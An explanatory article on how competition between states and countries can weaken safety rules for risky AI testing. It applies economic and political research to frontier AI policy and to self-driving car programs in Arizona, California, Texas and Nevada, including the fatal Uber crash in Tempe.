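# Competition between states and countries to host risky AI testing and deployment

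## How competition between jurisdictions can weaken safety rules, and when it does not

Regulatory competition occurs when governments set rules partly to attract or keep businesses that could locate elsewhere. The governments may be towns, US states or countries, and the rules may cover taxes, wages, pollution or safety. A company that can choose where to build a plant or run a trial compares each place's requirements, and officials who want the project know this. Some economists think this competition, much like competition between shops, pushes governments toward rules that residents want. Others expect a race to the bottom, in which every jurisdiction ends up with weaker rules than it would choose if all of them could agree.

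The argument that competition between jurisdictions weakens safety rules developed around factory pollution. People have since applied it to technologies that companies need to test in public, such as the self-driving cars that Uber moved to Arizona in 2016 after a dispute with California's regulators, and now to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A developer can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities in one jurisdiction, use it inside the company in another and release it to customers in a third. Light regulation in one jurisdiction can therefore affect people in another, either because the harm crosses borders or because their own government loosens its rules to compete.

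A company practices regulatory arbitrage when it places an activity where the rules suit it best. This leads to a race to the bottom only if governments respond to each other by loosening their rules. Arbitrage can happen without such a race, because the host may have had light rules for decades for its own reasons, and the state that loses the activity may keep its rules.

### What a host gains and a developer saves

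Officials court mobile businesses mainly for wages and tax revenue. A test program may bring little of either at first, perhaps employing some engineers, leasing a building and giving a few contracts to local suppliers. Officials hope the product will work and the company will then need factories, offices or data centers near the people who already know it. A governor can also announce, at no cost, that the state is attracting new technology.

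Light rules save developers money and time. Strict rules may require a permit before the first test, a trained person on hand to intervene, proof of insurance, and failure reports that competitors and journalists can read. Waiting for approval can cost a developer more than the paperwork does. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes how the Chinese company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while regulators completed a mandatory security assessment.

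Companies have to weigh these savings against the cost of moving. Konisky (2007), in *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*, borrows from earlier work by Harrison three factors that determine whether a government will give in: whether the company could credibly move, how much its departure would hurt, and how much changing the rule would damage the government politically. A steel mill with its own harbor would struggle to make a credible threat to move. A software company may seem far more mobile, but its staff, electricity supply and computing hardware can also make moving difficult. Officials therefore have to judge each exit threat, meaning a company's warning that it will leave, or withhold a product, if a government adopts a rule. Some of these threats are real and others are bluffs, and officials have less information than the company for telling them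 apart.

### Two states and one test program

An example shows when competition does damage. Two states each choose strict or light safety rules for a test program. Hosting the whole program is worth 10 to a state. The program causes total expected harm of 2 under strict rules and 12 under light ones. The whole program goes to the state with the lighter rules, or splits evenly between the two if their rules match.

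Part of the harm may be spillover harm, which falls on people outside the host jurisdiction. A share *s* of the harm stays with the host, and the rest falls on the other state. *Downwind and Out*, a study of power plants and their pollution, makes the general point that state and local governments have little incentive to consider the harm from pollution that leaves their borders. The same reasoning applies to any harm that crosses borders.

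If both states are strict, each gets half the benefit (5) and suffers half the harm (1), for a result of 4. If both are light, each gets 5 and suffers 6, for a result of −1. These two figures do not depend on *s*, because each state receives from its neighbor as much harm as it sends. Where the harm lands matters only when the rules differ:

| One state's result | All harm stays with the host | Three quarters stays | One quarter stays |
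|---|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It goes light, neighbor stays strict | −2 | 1 | 7 |
| It stays strict, neighbor goes light | 0 | −3 | −9 |
| Both light | −1 | −1 | −1 |

When all the harm stays in the host state, strict rules are the better choice whether the neighbor is strict (4 against −2) or light (0 against −1), because a state that undercuts its neighbor wins a program that does it more harm than good. When only a quarter of the harm stays, light rules are better against both a strict neighbor (7 against 4) and a light one (−1 against −9). Both states therefore choose light rules and get −1 each, when strict rules in both would have given them 4 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best individual choice leaves both worse off.

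The turning points come from comparing a state's payoffs under strict and light rules. If its neighbor is strict, the state gets 4 with strict rules and 10 − 12*s* with light ones, so light rules are better for it when *s* is below one half. If its neighbor has light rules, the state gets −12(1 − *s*) with strict rules, because it hosts nothing and still bears the spillover, and −1 with light ones. Light rules are then better for it when *s* is below eleven twelfths.

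Between one half and eleven twelfths, the best choice depends on what the neighbor does. At three quarters, a state with a strict neighbor does best by staying strict (4 against 1), and a state with a light neighbor does best by going light (−1 against −3). It is therefore stable for both states to be strict or for both to be light, because neither gains by changing its rule alone. Two strict states can stay strict for years, and two states with light rules can be stuck with them even though both would do better if both were strict. An agreement to stay strict is fairly easy to keep in this range, since neither state wants to break it once it trusts the other. Below one half, the agreement needs penalties because each state would gain by breaking it.

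A race can also start without spillover if hosting is valuable enough. If all the harm stays in the host state but hosting is worth 30 instead of 10, two strict states get 14 each, and a state that undercuts a strict neighbor gets 30 − 12 = 18. Two light states get 9 each, and a strict state with a light neighbor gets nothing. Each state therefore does better with light rules whatever its neighbor does, even though both would do better if both were strict. In this example, the dilemma appears once hosting is worth more than 22. A government may then accept harm to its own residents just to take the program from a neighbor.

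The example also assumes that exported harm falls on the other competitor. If it falls on third parties instead, the two states have less reason to agree to keep their rules strict. Suppose that hosting is again worth 10, but a tenth of the harm stays with the host and the rest falls on people outside both states. A pact to stay strict then gains each state only 0.5. It spares the outsiders 9, but they are less able to arrange it than the two states are.

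### When the rule follows the market

Competition between jurisdictions can weaken a location rule, which applies only to activity within the jurisdiction, because companies can escape it by moving the activity elsewhere. A market-access rule, by contrast, applies to anyone who sells or offers a product in the jurisdiction, wherever they made or tested it.

Suppose the developer wants to sell in both states, and each state admits only products whose testing met its own standard. If one state is strict, the developer must meet the strict standard wherever it tests. The other state then gains nothing from light rules, because the developer cannot take advantage of them. The program stays evenly split, and each state gets 4. Their payoffs fall to −1 each only if both choose light rules, and either state can prevent that by choosing strict ones.

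The protection that market-access rules offer has limits. It depends on the developer needing the strict state's customers. If complying costs more than sales there would earn, the developer withdraws, and the strict state loses a product and again faces pressure to weaken its rules. The rule must also cover the testing itself. Many product rules apply only to the finished product, and a company may be able to sell a strict version in one place and a lax version everywhere else. Market-access rules also don't apply to a model that a developer uses only inside the company, because it is never sold.

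Under some conditions, a large market with strict rules can lead other jurisdictions to tighten theirs. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's car emission standards. Carmakers that had already built cleaner cars for California had less reason to fight similar standards elsewhere, and other states adopted them. Saikawa's *Policy Diffusion of Automobile Emission Standards* places such cases in a wider debate about whether countries compete by weakening or strengthening their rules. It cites Prakash and Potoski's argument that a country's main export markets influence whether it adopts ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental standard.

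The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the European Union's version the Brussels effect. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes two forms of it. In the de facto form, companies outside the EU follow EU rules even where no law requires it. In the de jure form, other governments adopt similar laws. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who study the politics of AI regulation, cite Apple as an example of the de facto form, because it switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU mandated them.

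Companies' compliance with a foreign rule can lead their own government to adopt it. *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'* (Smuha, 2021) describes how this happens. When country A adopts a rule, companies in country B that export to A have to bear the cost of complying, while competitors that sell only in B do not. The exporters, which usually resist regulation, then lobby B to adopt the same rule so that their competitors bear the cost too.

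### The case for letting jurisdictions compete

In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout proposed an optimistic theory of competition between jurisdictions. In his model, residents choose among towns by their taxes and services, much as shoppers choose among goods. Some people want good schools and will pay for them, others want low taxes, and with enough towns each can find one that suits them. On this view, differences between jurisdictions benefit residents by giving them choices, and a national standard takes some of those choices away.

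In 1992 the law professor Richard Revesz used this reasoning against the standard argument for federal pollution rules in the United States. His restatement, Revesz (1997), in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, compares states to companies that sell widgets. States sell the right to locate within their borders, and the price is the taxes and rules a company must accept. Competition among widget sellers is good for society, and nobody wants a federal law that keeps widgets expensive. Revesz asks why anybody should want one that keeps location rights expensive.

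He relied on a formal model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab. In the model, many small jurisdictions compete for capital that can move freely, while workers cannot move and no pollution crosses a border. Each jurisdiction sets a tax on capital and a limit on emissions. More capital raises wages but makes the air dirtier, so each jurisdiction tightens its limit until going further would lower wages by more than the cleaner air is worth to residents. It sets the tax just high enough to cover the services that capital uses. The jurisdictions could not improve on this result by coordinating. The first column of the table above shows the same result, because there too the people who gain from the activity bear its harm.

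Revesz accepted that the result can fail. If a state needs to raise net revenue from capital, perhaps because it has no better tax, each new plant brings a surplus, and the state will loosen its pollution rules too far to get it. The prize of 30 in the example had roughly this effect. But a state that subsidizes a prestigious plant has the opposite incentive and may set its rules too strictly. Models with a few large firms instead of perfect competition can also produce either outcome. Revesz concluded that theory gives no general reason for federal minimum standards, since it predicts overly strict rules about as readily as overly lax ones.

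He also distinguished the race to the bottom from spillover harm, which he considered a sound reason for national action. The two call for different remedies. A state could keep its own air clean while building tall smokestacks at its border that send the smoke to its neighbors. A national standard for air quality within each state does little to prevent this, and a state may even meet the standard because it exports its pollution. A limit on the pollution that crosses the border would address the problem directly. By his classification, the quarter-share case above is a spillover problem, and making the host pay for the harm it exports would end it without a common safety standard.

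A national rule on one kind of harm may shift the competition between states to other areas of law. Suppose one state attracts industry with weak pollution rules and another with weak worker protection. A federal pollution standard raises costs only in the first state, which may then cut worker protection to win companies back. If a federal rule covers worker protection too, the competition moves to consumer law, then to taxes. Revesz concluded that the race-to-the-bottom argument, followed to its end, leaves states with no powers at all. That seems too strong, because a government may care a great deal about preventing one kind of harm and accept some extra competition over taxes to do so.

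Critics attacked the assumptions behind Oates and Schwab's result. In *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, Oates (2001) conceded much of the critics' case. The result requires governments that are too small to affect the national capital market, do not act strategically toward their neighbors, and have every tax instrument they need. Oates also divided pollution into three kinds by where it does harm. Some stays local, as with drinking water. Some, such as carbon dioxide, does the same damage wherever it is released, so no local government controls its own exposure. The most common kind does some harm at home and some in neighboring jurisdictions. Oates saw a presumption in favor of local standards only for pollution that stays local.

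In *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, Swire (1996) distinguished two claims that the phrase "race to the bottom" combines. The first is that competition may make rules laxer, and the second is that the laxer rules may be worse for the people who live under them. The first can be true without the second, because the old rules may have been too strict. Evidence that governments loosen rules in response to each other can therefore establish a race to laxity, but whether the laxer rules are worse depends on how much harm the old rules were preventing, and for whom.

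### Evidence from environmental enforcement

Engel (1997), in *State Environmental Standard-Setting*, criticized Revesz's side for having little evidence. She surveyed state environmental regulators and reviewed research on where companies locate. She found that many states did relax standards to attract or keep industry, but that environmental standards had such a small effect on companies' choices that the states probably gained little. If so, these states caused real harm because they wrongly believed that looser standards would draw industry. However, Konisky notes that later studies did find investment responding to differences in how strictly states regulate.

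Political scientists then tested how states behave. US pollution law is a good test case because Congress sets many of the standards but leaves much of the enforcement to the states. A state that wants to please industry cannot repeal the Clean Air Act, but it can enforce it less. Race-to-the-bottom theory predicts that a state that is stricter than its economic competitors should ease off, while one that is already laxer should have no reason to tighten. Similar changes across states would not be enough to show such a race, since states may copy each other's good ideas or react to the same recession.

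Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, followed states over time and measured the gap between each state's enforcement of surface mining rules and that of its regional competitors. States adjusted their enforcement when it was stricter than their competitors', but the competitors' enforcement had no significant effect when it was the stricter of the two.

A year later, Konisky (2007) reported a different result in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*. He used yearly data on state enforcement of federal air, water and hazardous waste law from 1985 to 2000 to model how each state's effort responded to that of the states it competes with for investment. States clearly responded to one another, both when doing so would make them more attractive to investors and when it would make them less attractive. Konisky considered this as good a case for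 a race to the top as for a race to the bottom.

Other studies Konisky reviewed also gave mixed results. Fredriksson and Millimet compared what manufacturers in each state spent on cutting pollution, and found that states followed their stricter neighbors and ignored laxer ones, the opposite of what Woods found. Levinson found no convincing evidence that competition increased in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration gave states more control. Konisky also tested for a race to the bottom among the states that should be most susceptible to one, those with small, slow-growing or polluting economies or with industries that move easily. Only the size of the economy seemed to matter, and only modestly.

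Konisky and Woods later worked together on *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, which examined state enforcement of surface mining and air pollution rules over 35 years and found the lopsided pattern in both. In surface mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents. The air pollution result is more telling because Konisky's earlier study had looked for the pattern there and not found it. The 35-year record deserves more weight than a 16-year one, though it leaves out water and hazardous waste.

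States also compete through statutes. "No More Stringent" laws forbid a state's own agencies to regulate emissions more strictly than federal law requires. In *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, Woods (2021) found that competition for investment helped these laws spread. Regulators' attitudes are also consistent with such competition. In *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument*, Konisky used a survey of state environmental managers and found them sensitive to how their decisions affect industry.

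Together, the studies strongly indicate that US states take their competitors into account when they enforce environmental law, and the best recent evidence suggests that they relax enforcement more readily than they tighten it. How far this applies to new technology is less certain. The studies covered mines and power plants, which are old industries under federal standards, so the states were competing over enforcement above a legal minimum. A state trying to attract an experimental technology often has no such minimum. On the other hand, a developer with a single test program gives rival states far fewer chances to react than decades of routine inspections do.

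### Arbitrage, fragmentation and the AI race

Smuha was among the first to ask whether this theory fits AI. She took from the literature five conditions under which regulatory competition should produce good rules, and doubted that most of them hold for AI. Governments do have the power to set their own AI rules. But it is hard to compare how well different regimes work, national legislatures correct mistakes more slowly than Tiebout's towns, and moving talent, capital and computing infrastructure is expensive. The last condition is that little harm crosses borders. Smuha thought that a country would usually protect its own residents, and that this would also protect people elsewhere. She made an exception for systems that cause harm only abroad, such as tools for cyberattacks or for meddling in foreign elections, because the host country may feel no need to act against them.

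High moving costs make it harder for dissatisfied companies to leave bad regimes, as they would in the Tiebout ideal, but they also weaken companies' threats to leave. In 2021 Smuha did not think the feared race to the bottom had fully materialized. Governments were competing to write the rules that others would copy, and international bodies were moving toward common principles. Most of those principles were voluntary, however, so a government could endorse them and remain free to undercut its neighbors.

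*AI regulation* (Lancieri et al., 2025) describes two bad options for governments. If countries keep different rules and tolerate evasion, companies practice regulatory arbitrage. If each country enforces its own rules against everyone who serves its residents, the world market splits, and developers have to build separate products or stay out of some countries. Common rules would avoid both problems, but governments disagree about what they want and consider AI too important to compromise on.

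In the model by Lancieri and colleagues, a government first decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. The government can tolerate the evasion or step up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad that affects its residents, which turns a location rule into something closer to a market-access rule. Finally, a company may leave the market if it decides that access isn't worth complying for. Lancieri and colleagues expected a mixture they call strategic fragmentation, in which countries insist on their own rules where they care most and cooperate selectively elsewhere. They thought a Brussels effect for AI was unlikely in the short to medium term. They also warned that companies could bring about harmonization by persuading every major government to adopt the same weak rules.

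Abiri argues that competition for national power can lead governments to loosen AI safety rules even if their developers have no intention of leaving. In what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", governments drop safety oversight because they fear that a rival power will reach the most capable AI first. His main examples are the United States and China. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, calling its requirements a threat to American technological leadership. China's 2023 rules on generative AI kept strict controls on content but dropped the blanket licensing proposed in the draft. Abiri acknowledges that the Chinese evidence is circumstantial, because outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements and successive drafts.

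AI companies have warned the US government that development could move abroad, but not always because of safety rules. According to Abiri, OpenAI warned that regulatory arbitrage would send AI development to places with minimal oversight. Anthropic said that American developers might have to relocate overseas if they could not get enough energy.

Abiri replies that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if a lead in AI lasts, oversight slows developers enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first makes a country safer on balance. He disputes the first condition by citing a public ranking of chatbots, where the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. He disputes the second by pointing to the regulatory sandbox run by Britain's financial regulator. A regulatory sandbox lets a company operate under waived or relaxed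 rules for a limited time under supervision, and firms in the British one reached the market faster and raised more money. He disputes the third by arguing that hasty release spreads dangerous abilities to adversaries as well.

The second reply is the weakest. Firms that win a place in a sandbox and complete their tests were probably stronger than average to begin with. Abiri cites Baidu's six-month wait to show that China regulates too, but that is a real delay in a field where, on his own evidence, leads last for months. Safety rules can slow developers down, and a government that believes it is in a race will notice the delay. Abiri's better argument is that if a rival can catch up within a year, the head start is temporary, while the abilities that both sides have released without safeguards stay in circulation.

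The jurisdiction most likely to cut its safety rules may be the one that thinks it is losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) offers some experimental support for this. Participants played a simplified race in which they could develop safely or unsafely. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Appetite for risk alone did not explain the choices. However, the players represented developers, and governments may behave differently because voters, courts and legislatures slow them down.

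## Self-driving cars in Arizona, California, Texas and Nevada

Self-driving cars were among the first AI products that American states competed to host. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards for vehicles, while states license drivers and police the roads. Software that drives a car falls partly under both federal and state authority, and NHTSA had no standard for it when companies began testing on public roads. States could therefore make their own requirements as strict or as loose as they liked.

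California issued its first testing regulations in 2014. They required companies to get a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and to have a trained operator sit in the car, ready to take over. Companies also had to report crashes and, once a year, the number of disengagements, meaning times when the software gave up control or the operator took it.

Arizona chose a much lighter approach. In August 2015 Governor Doug Ducey signed an executive order that allowed tests with or without a person in the car and required no application. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reviewed the order in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It found that the order's only condition on automated driving was that someone, inside the car or elsewhere,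 should direct the car's movement if necessary. Ducey also told state agencies to support the tests, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*.

### Uber leaves San Francisco

Ducey set up a Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee, drawn mostly from state agencies. He presented it as a way to "remain competitive in today's economy", according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Arizona Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee*. Kevin Biesty, a committee member from the transportation department, said in Fronteras Desk's *Arizona Self-Driving Cars Oversight Committee Aims To Get Ahead Of Technology* that members were looking for ways to advance the technology and get rid of any regulation that could get in the way. The committee first met on August 15, 2016, for 42 minutes, to watch a slide presentation and hear public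 comment. It met only once more, ABC15's *Governor's Office* reported.

Uber began testing in Phoenix that same month without telling the public. The Guardian learned this from emails between the company and the governor's staff, according to The Hill's *Arizona governor, Uber kept self-driving car program secret*, published after the fatal crash in 2018. The governor's office told ABC15 that the story was completely false and that there had been no secret testing. The emails show that the governor's staff knew about the tests. According to 12 News, an Uber executive had written to Ducey's deputy chief of staff that testing would start "this weekend" with safety drivers at the wheel.

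In December 2016, Uber started carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a California permit. The company argued that it didn't need one because the state's rules covered only cars that could drive without a human watching, which its cars could not do. The permit cost $150, and 20 other companies already had one. On December 21, the DMV revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars.

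The next morning the cars left for Arizona by truck (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State*). Ducey welcomed them at the Capitol with the words "California may not want you" and added that Arizona did. In its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016), the Arizona Department of Transportation promoted the state as ideal for such tests, partly because it required no special permits or licensing.

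Uber's move to Arizona was an unusually pure case of regulatory arbitrage. Uber needed only a truck and a day on the road to move its cars, and it kept its San Francisco office. It also avoided little by leaving, since it obtained a California permit in March 2017 and resumed testing there. The dispute seems to have been more about whether the state could demand a permit and public reports at all than about the burden of providing them. California did not loosen its rule to win the cars back.

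Arizona gained a modest number of jobs from Uber's testing. By March 2018 Uber had 40 test cars in Tempe, a city next to Phoenix. It employed 254 vehicle operators there, whose work was largely to sit in the cars and watch them drive, along with 16 supervisors and some administrative staff. The self-driving division kept its headquarters in Pittsburgh.

A crash in Tempe would harm people in Arizona, which gave the state a reason to be strict. Its officials may have valued the program more than they feared the harm, or they may have thought the risk was low. In public statements, they talked a lot about jobs and innovation but said little about how they assessed the danger.

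### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, one of Uber's Volvos hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. The software was driving, with an operator in the driver's seat and no passengers. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The car's main sensors were radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

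| Seconds before impact | What the software detected | How it responded |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, by radar | Predicted no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, by lidar | Treated it as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle, then an unknown object, switching several times | Predicted that it was standing still or traveling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Treated it as stationary, then as traveling along the next lane |
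| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle fully in the car's path | Recognized an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The same bicycle | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

The sensors had first detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away, early enough for the car to stop. The car was traveling at 44 mph and could have stopped from that speed in roughly 140 feet, even within the limits Uber had set on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake.

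The software failed to predict where Herzberg was going. It used an object's past positions to project a path, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Each time it changed Herzberg's classification from "vehicle" to "unknown object" or "bicycle", it treated her as a new object with no history of crossing the road. Uber's engineers also hadn't designed the software to consider that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be trying to cross.

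Uber's handling of emergencies made this worse. Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they added a one-second delay in which the software checked the hazard or the operator could take over. The operator got no warning when the delay began. After the delay, the car braked hard only if full braking could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it slowed gently, although harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during automated driving.

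Preventing the crash therefore depended on the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and back up one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked only afterwards. Four nights later, a police officer drove the same car slowly toward the spot and could see a person at the roadside from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

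The operator had driven this loop 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB attributed her distraction to automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a system that nearly always works. Uber had reduced her protection against it in the autumn of 2017 by cutting the crew from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Managers seldom checked the video from the cameras pointed at operators. In the checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy and fired nine. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of road tests.

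The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors, and traced both to an "inadequate safety culture". It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

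A California-style permit might have prevented Uber's fatal crash in Arizona, but the evidence does not establish that it would have. An Arizona official reviewing an application might have asked why a single operator was enough, or what would happen if that person looked away, and Uber would have had to answer before testing began. But Uber already had a phone policy that it barely enforced, and it might not have followed a good written plan either. California also allowed a single operator. Pennsylvania, where Uber tested in Pittsburgh, had no testing guidance at the time.

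Uber fixed the technical faults quickly. In its own simulation of the crash, a software version from September 2018 recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid her. Uber also restored Volvo's emergency braking and put a second person back in the car. The company could have taken these precautions before the crash, but nobody in Arizona's government was responsible for asking for them.

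### Arizona keeps its rules

Ducey suspended Uber's testing on March 26, eight days after the crash (Korosec, 2018, *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor*). Uber had already stopped its tests everywhere, and it closed the Tempe operation in May. The suspension applied only to Uber, so other developers could still test in Arizona as Uber had.

Less than three weeks before the crash, Ducey had signed a second executive order covering cars with nobody inside. Their developers had to state in writing that the cars met federal standards or had an exemption, could reach a reasonably safe state on their own if the system failed, and met registration and insurance requirements. The department had no process for checking these statements. Developers with an operator in the car, like Uber, did not have to submit a statement. The legislature put much of the order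 into law in 2021, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*.

The oversight committee ceased to be a public body. State officials renamed it the Connected and Automated Vehicle Team, an informal group that shares information and makes no decisions on applications, according to a department spokesman quoted by Phoenix New Times. Arizona did not require test reports from companies like Uber, so the committee had no regular supply of safety data to review. In September 2025, slides from the Arizona Department of Transportation (2025) still listed "What AV data are valuable?" among the questions for the future and described reporting requirements as a possibility.

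The NTSB recommended that Arizona require every developer to apply for a permit with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and appoint experts to review each application before granting one. It also recommended that NHTSA make its voluntary safety self-assessment mandatory and evaluate the submissions. Only 16 developers had submitted one by late 2019, while 62 held permits to test in California. Jennifer Homendy, then a member of the NTSB, blamed the state and federal governments for failing to regulate, according to *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash* in FreightWaves.

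Neither NHTSA nor Arizona appears to have done what the NTSB asked. In March 2023 the NTSB (2023) classified NHTSA's response to both of its recommendations as unacceptable and was still waiting for a response from Arizona. Both recommendations to NHTSA are on the agency's list of open recommendations, which runs to January 2024. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives closing dates for the recommendations to Uber and to the association of state motor vehicle administrators, but not for the two to Arizona.

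In 2017, between Uber's arrival in Arizona and the crash, Texas, Nevada, Georgia and Tennessee passed laws that allowed cars to drive without a human inside. Legislators might have been competing to attract developers or copying a policy they thought was good, and the timing is consistent with both.

Pennsylvania tightened its approach after the crash, and its transportation department published testing guidance in July 2018. Officials told the NTSB that Uber's conduct in Tempe had significantly influenced the guidance. A developer that wanted to test above 25 mph needed either a second person in the front seat or an operator with enhanced training. The process was voluntary, but all six developers in the state applied, and officials asked each of them for more information before granting a permit. Developers seem to have wanted the state's approval enough to accept its questions. Uber, one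 of the six, resumed testing in Pittsburgh with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 mph.

### California suspends Cruise

Five years after the Tempe crash, California used its permit power against Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On October 24, the California Department of Motor Vehicles immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Officials judged the cars unsafe for public operation and accused Cruise of misrepresenting the cars' safety. They said Cruise had first shown them video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this.

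Cruise could have shifted its operations out of California more easily than Uber did in 2016, because it was already operating in Arizona and Texas, and neither state had suspended it. But two days after California's suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless service in every state. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

California's rule had legal force only within the state, but it had effects in Phoenix and Austin because Cruise's cars ran the same software everywhere. A finding that they were unsafe in San Francisco was a reason to distrust them in Austin. Federal investigators and Cruise's own passengers could also read the DMV's decision. Unlike Cruise, Uber could present itself as the victim of bureaucracy, because it had left California over paperwork, before anyone had been hurt.

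### Texas and Nevada introduce permits

Texas allowed driverless cars in 2017 without a state permit and barred its cities from regulating them. In 2025 the legislature added a state authorization through Senate Bill 2807, which the state could enforce from May 28, 2026. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* describes how it works. A company that carries passengers or goods without a human driver must acknowledge in writing that each vehicle

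- can obey traffic law and complies with federal law on automated driving
- has a recording device
- can reach a safe state if its driving system fails
- has registration, title and insurance.

The company must also certify that it has given the state police a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the vehicle. The authorization is free and does not expire. Texas has moved to a system similar to Arizona's written statement, but the state can also revoke the authorization.

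Officials can suspend, restrict, cancel or revoke a company's authorization if a vehicle is not in safe operating condition and endangers the public, meaning that its operation has caused or is likely to cause serious bodily injury. They must first notify the company and give it time to correct the problem, whereas California suspended Cruise in a single day. The company can then ask for a review, and after that for a hearing before a separate state office. If the hearing does not take place within 60 days of the department's request, the company automatically gets its authorization back.

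Texas's Senate Bill 2807 would not have covered Uber's program in Tempe, because it applies only to commercial trips without a human driver. Uber had an operator in the car and was not carrying passengers. A state that wanted to prevent crashes like the one that killed Herzberg would need to regulate testing as well as commercial service.

An early example from Austin shows how officials may struggle to apply the threshold of serious injury. By January 2026 cars from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had failed to stop properly for school buses there about two dozen times, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one car passing a bus that was loading pupils on January 12. None of the incidents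 involved a collision, and Waymo maintained that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Before anyone had been hurt, Texas officials would have to decide whether such conduct was likely to injure a child seriously. In this case Texas could not yet enforce its authorization rules, and the investigators were federal.

Nevada gives its regulator more say before the cars arrive. In June 2026, Tesla asked the Nevada Transportation Authority for permission to run up to 5,000 robotaxis in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. An interim order of July 27 allowed 10. Popa (2026) reported in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* that the authority confined them to the Las Vegas Strip corridor and to roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less. It banned airport pickups and required "appropriate human supervision". Tesla also had to report any crash, security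 incident or system failure within five working days.

On August 20 the commissioners voted unanimously to allow the 5,000. The regulator's announcement, *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (Nevada Department of Business & Industry, 2026), gives this as the limit for the first 12 months after Tesla's permit takes effect. Waymo and Aviari each received a limit of 1,000. Before carrying anyone, the companies must document vehicle inspections, obtain insurance and submit their fares. They must report crashes and get approval for any change to their service area, and they cannot serve the main airport without separate permission from the county.

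Nevada raised Tesla's limit from 10 cars to 5,000 in under a month, but the 10-car limit belonged to a temporary permit and the higher one to a full permit, so the comparison exaggerates how much the regulator relaxed its position. The limit is also much larger than the fleet. Tesla representatives said at the August meeting that they had no immediate plan to put all 5,000 cars on the road, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉获内华达州批准，可部署最多5000辆Robotaxi* (2026). Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a limit of 100 in Nevada and was running about 50.

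The regulator's announcement gives no sign that commissioners were matching an offer from Texas or Arizona. But Nevada gave up an easy safeguard, which was to raise the limit in steps, to 100 cars and then 1,000, as each fleet built up a crash record. Tesla can now add many more cars before it needs to ask the regulator again.

### Did California lose the industry?

State records give only a partial count of the cars. Arizona publishes the names of companies, Texas has each company keep a list of its active vehicles, and Nevada sets limits that may be far above the number in use. Waymo's own figures are more helpful. In November 2025 it had about 2,500 robotaxis, with roughly 1,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area, 700 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix, 200 in Austin and 100 in Atlanta. About two thirds of Waymo's fleet, the largest in the United States, was in California, the state with the most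 demanding permits.

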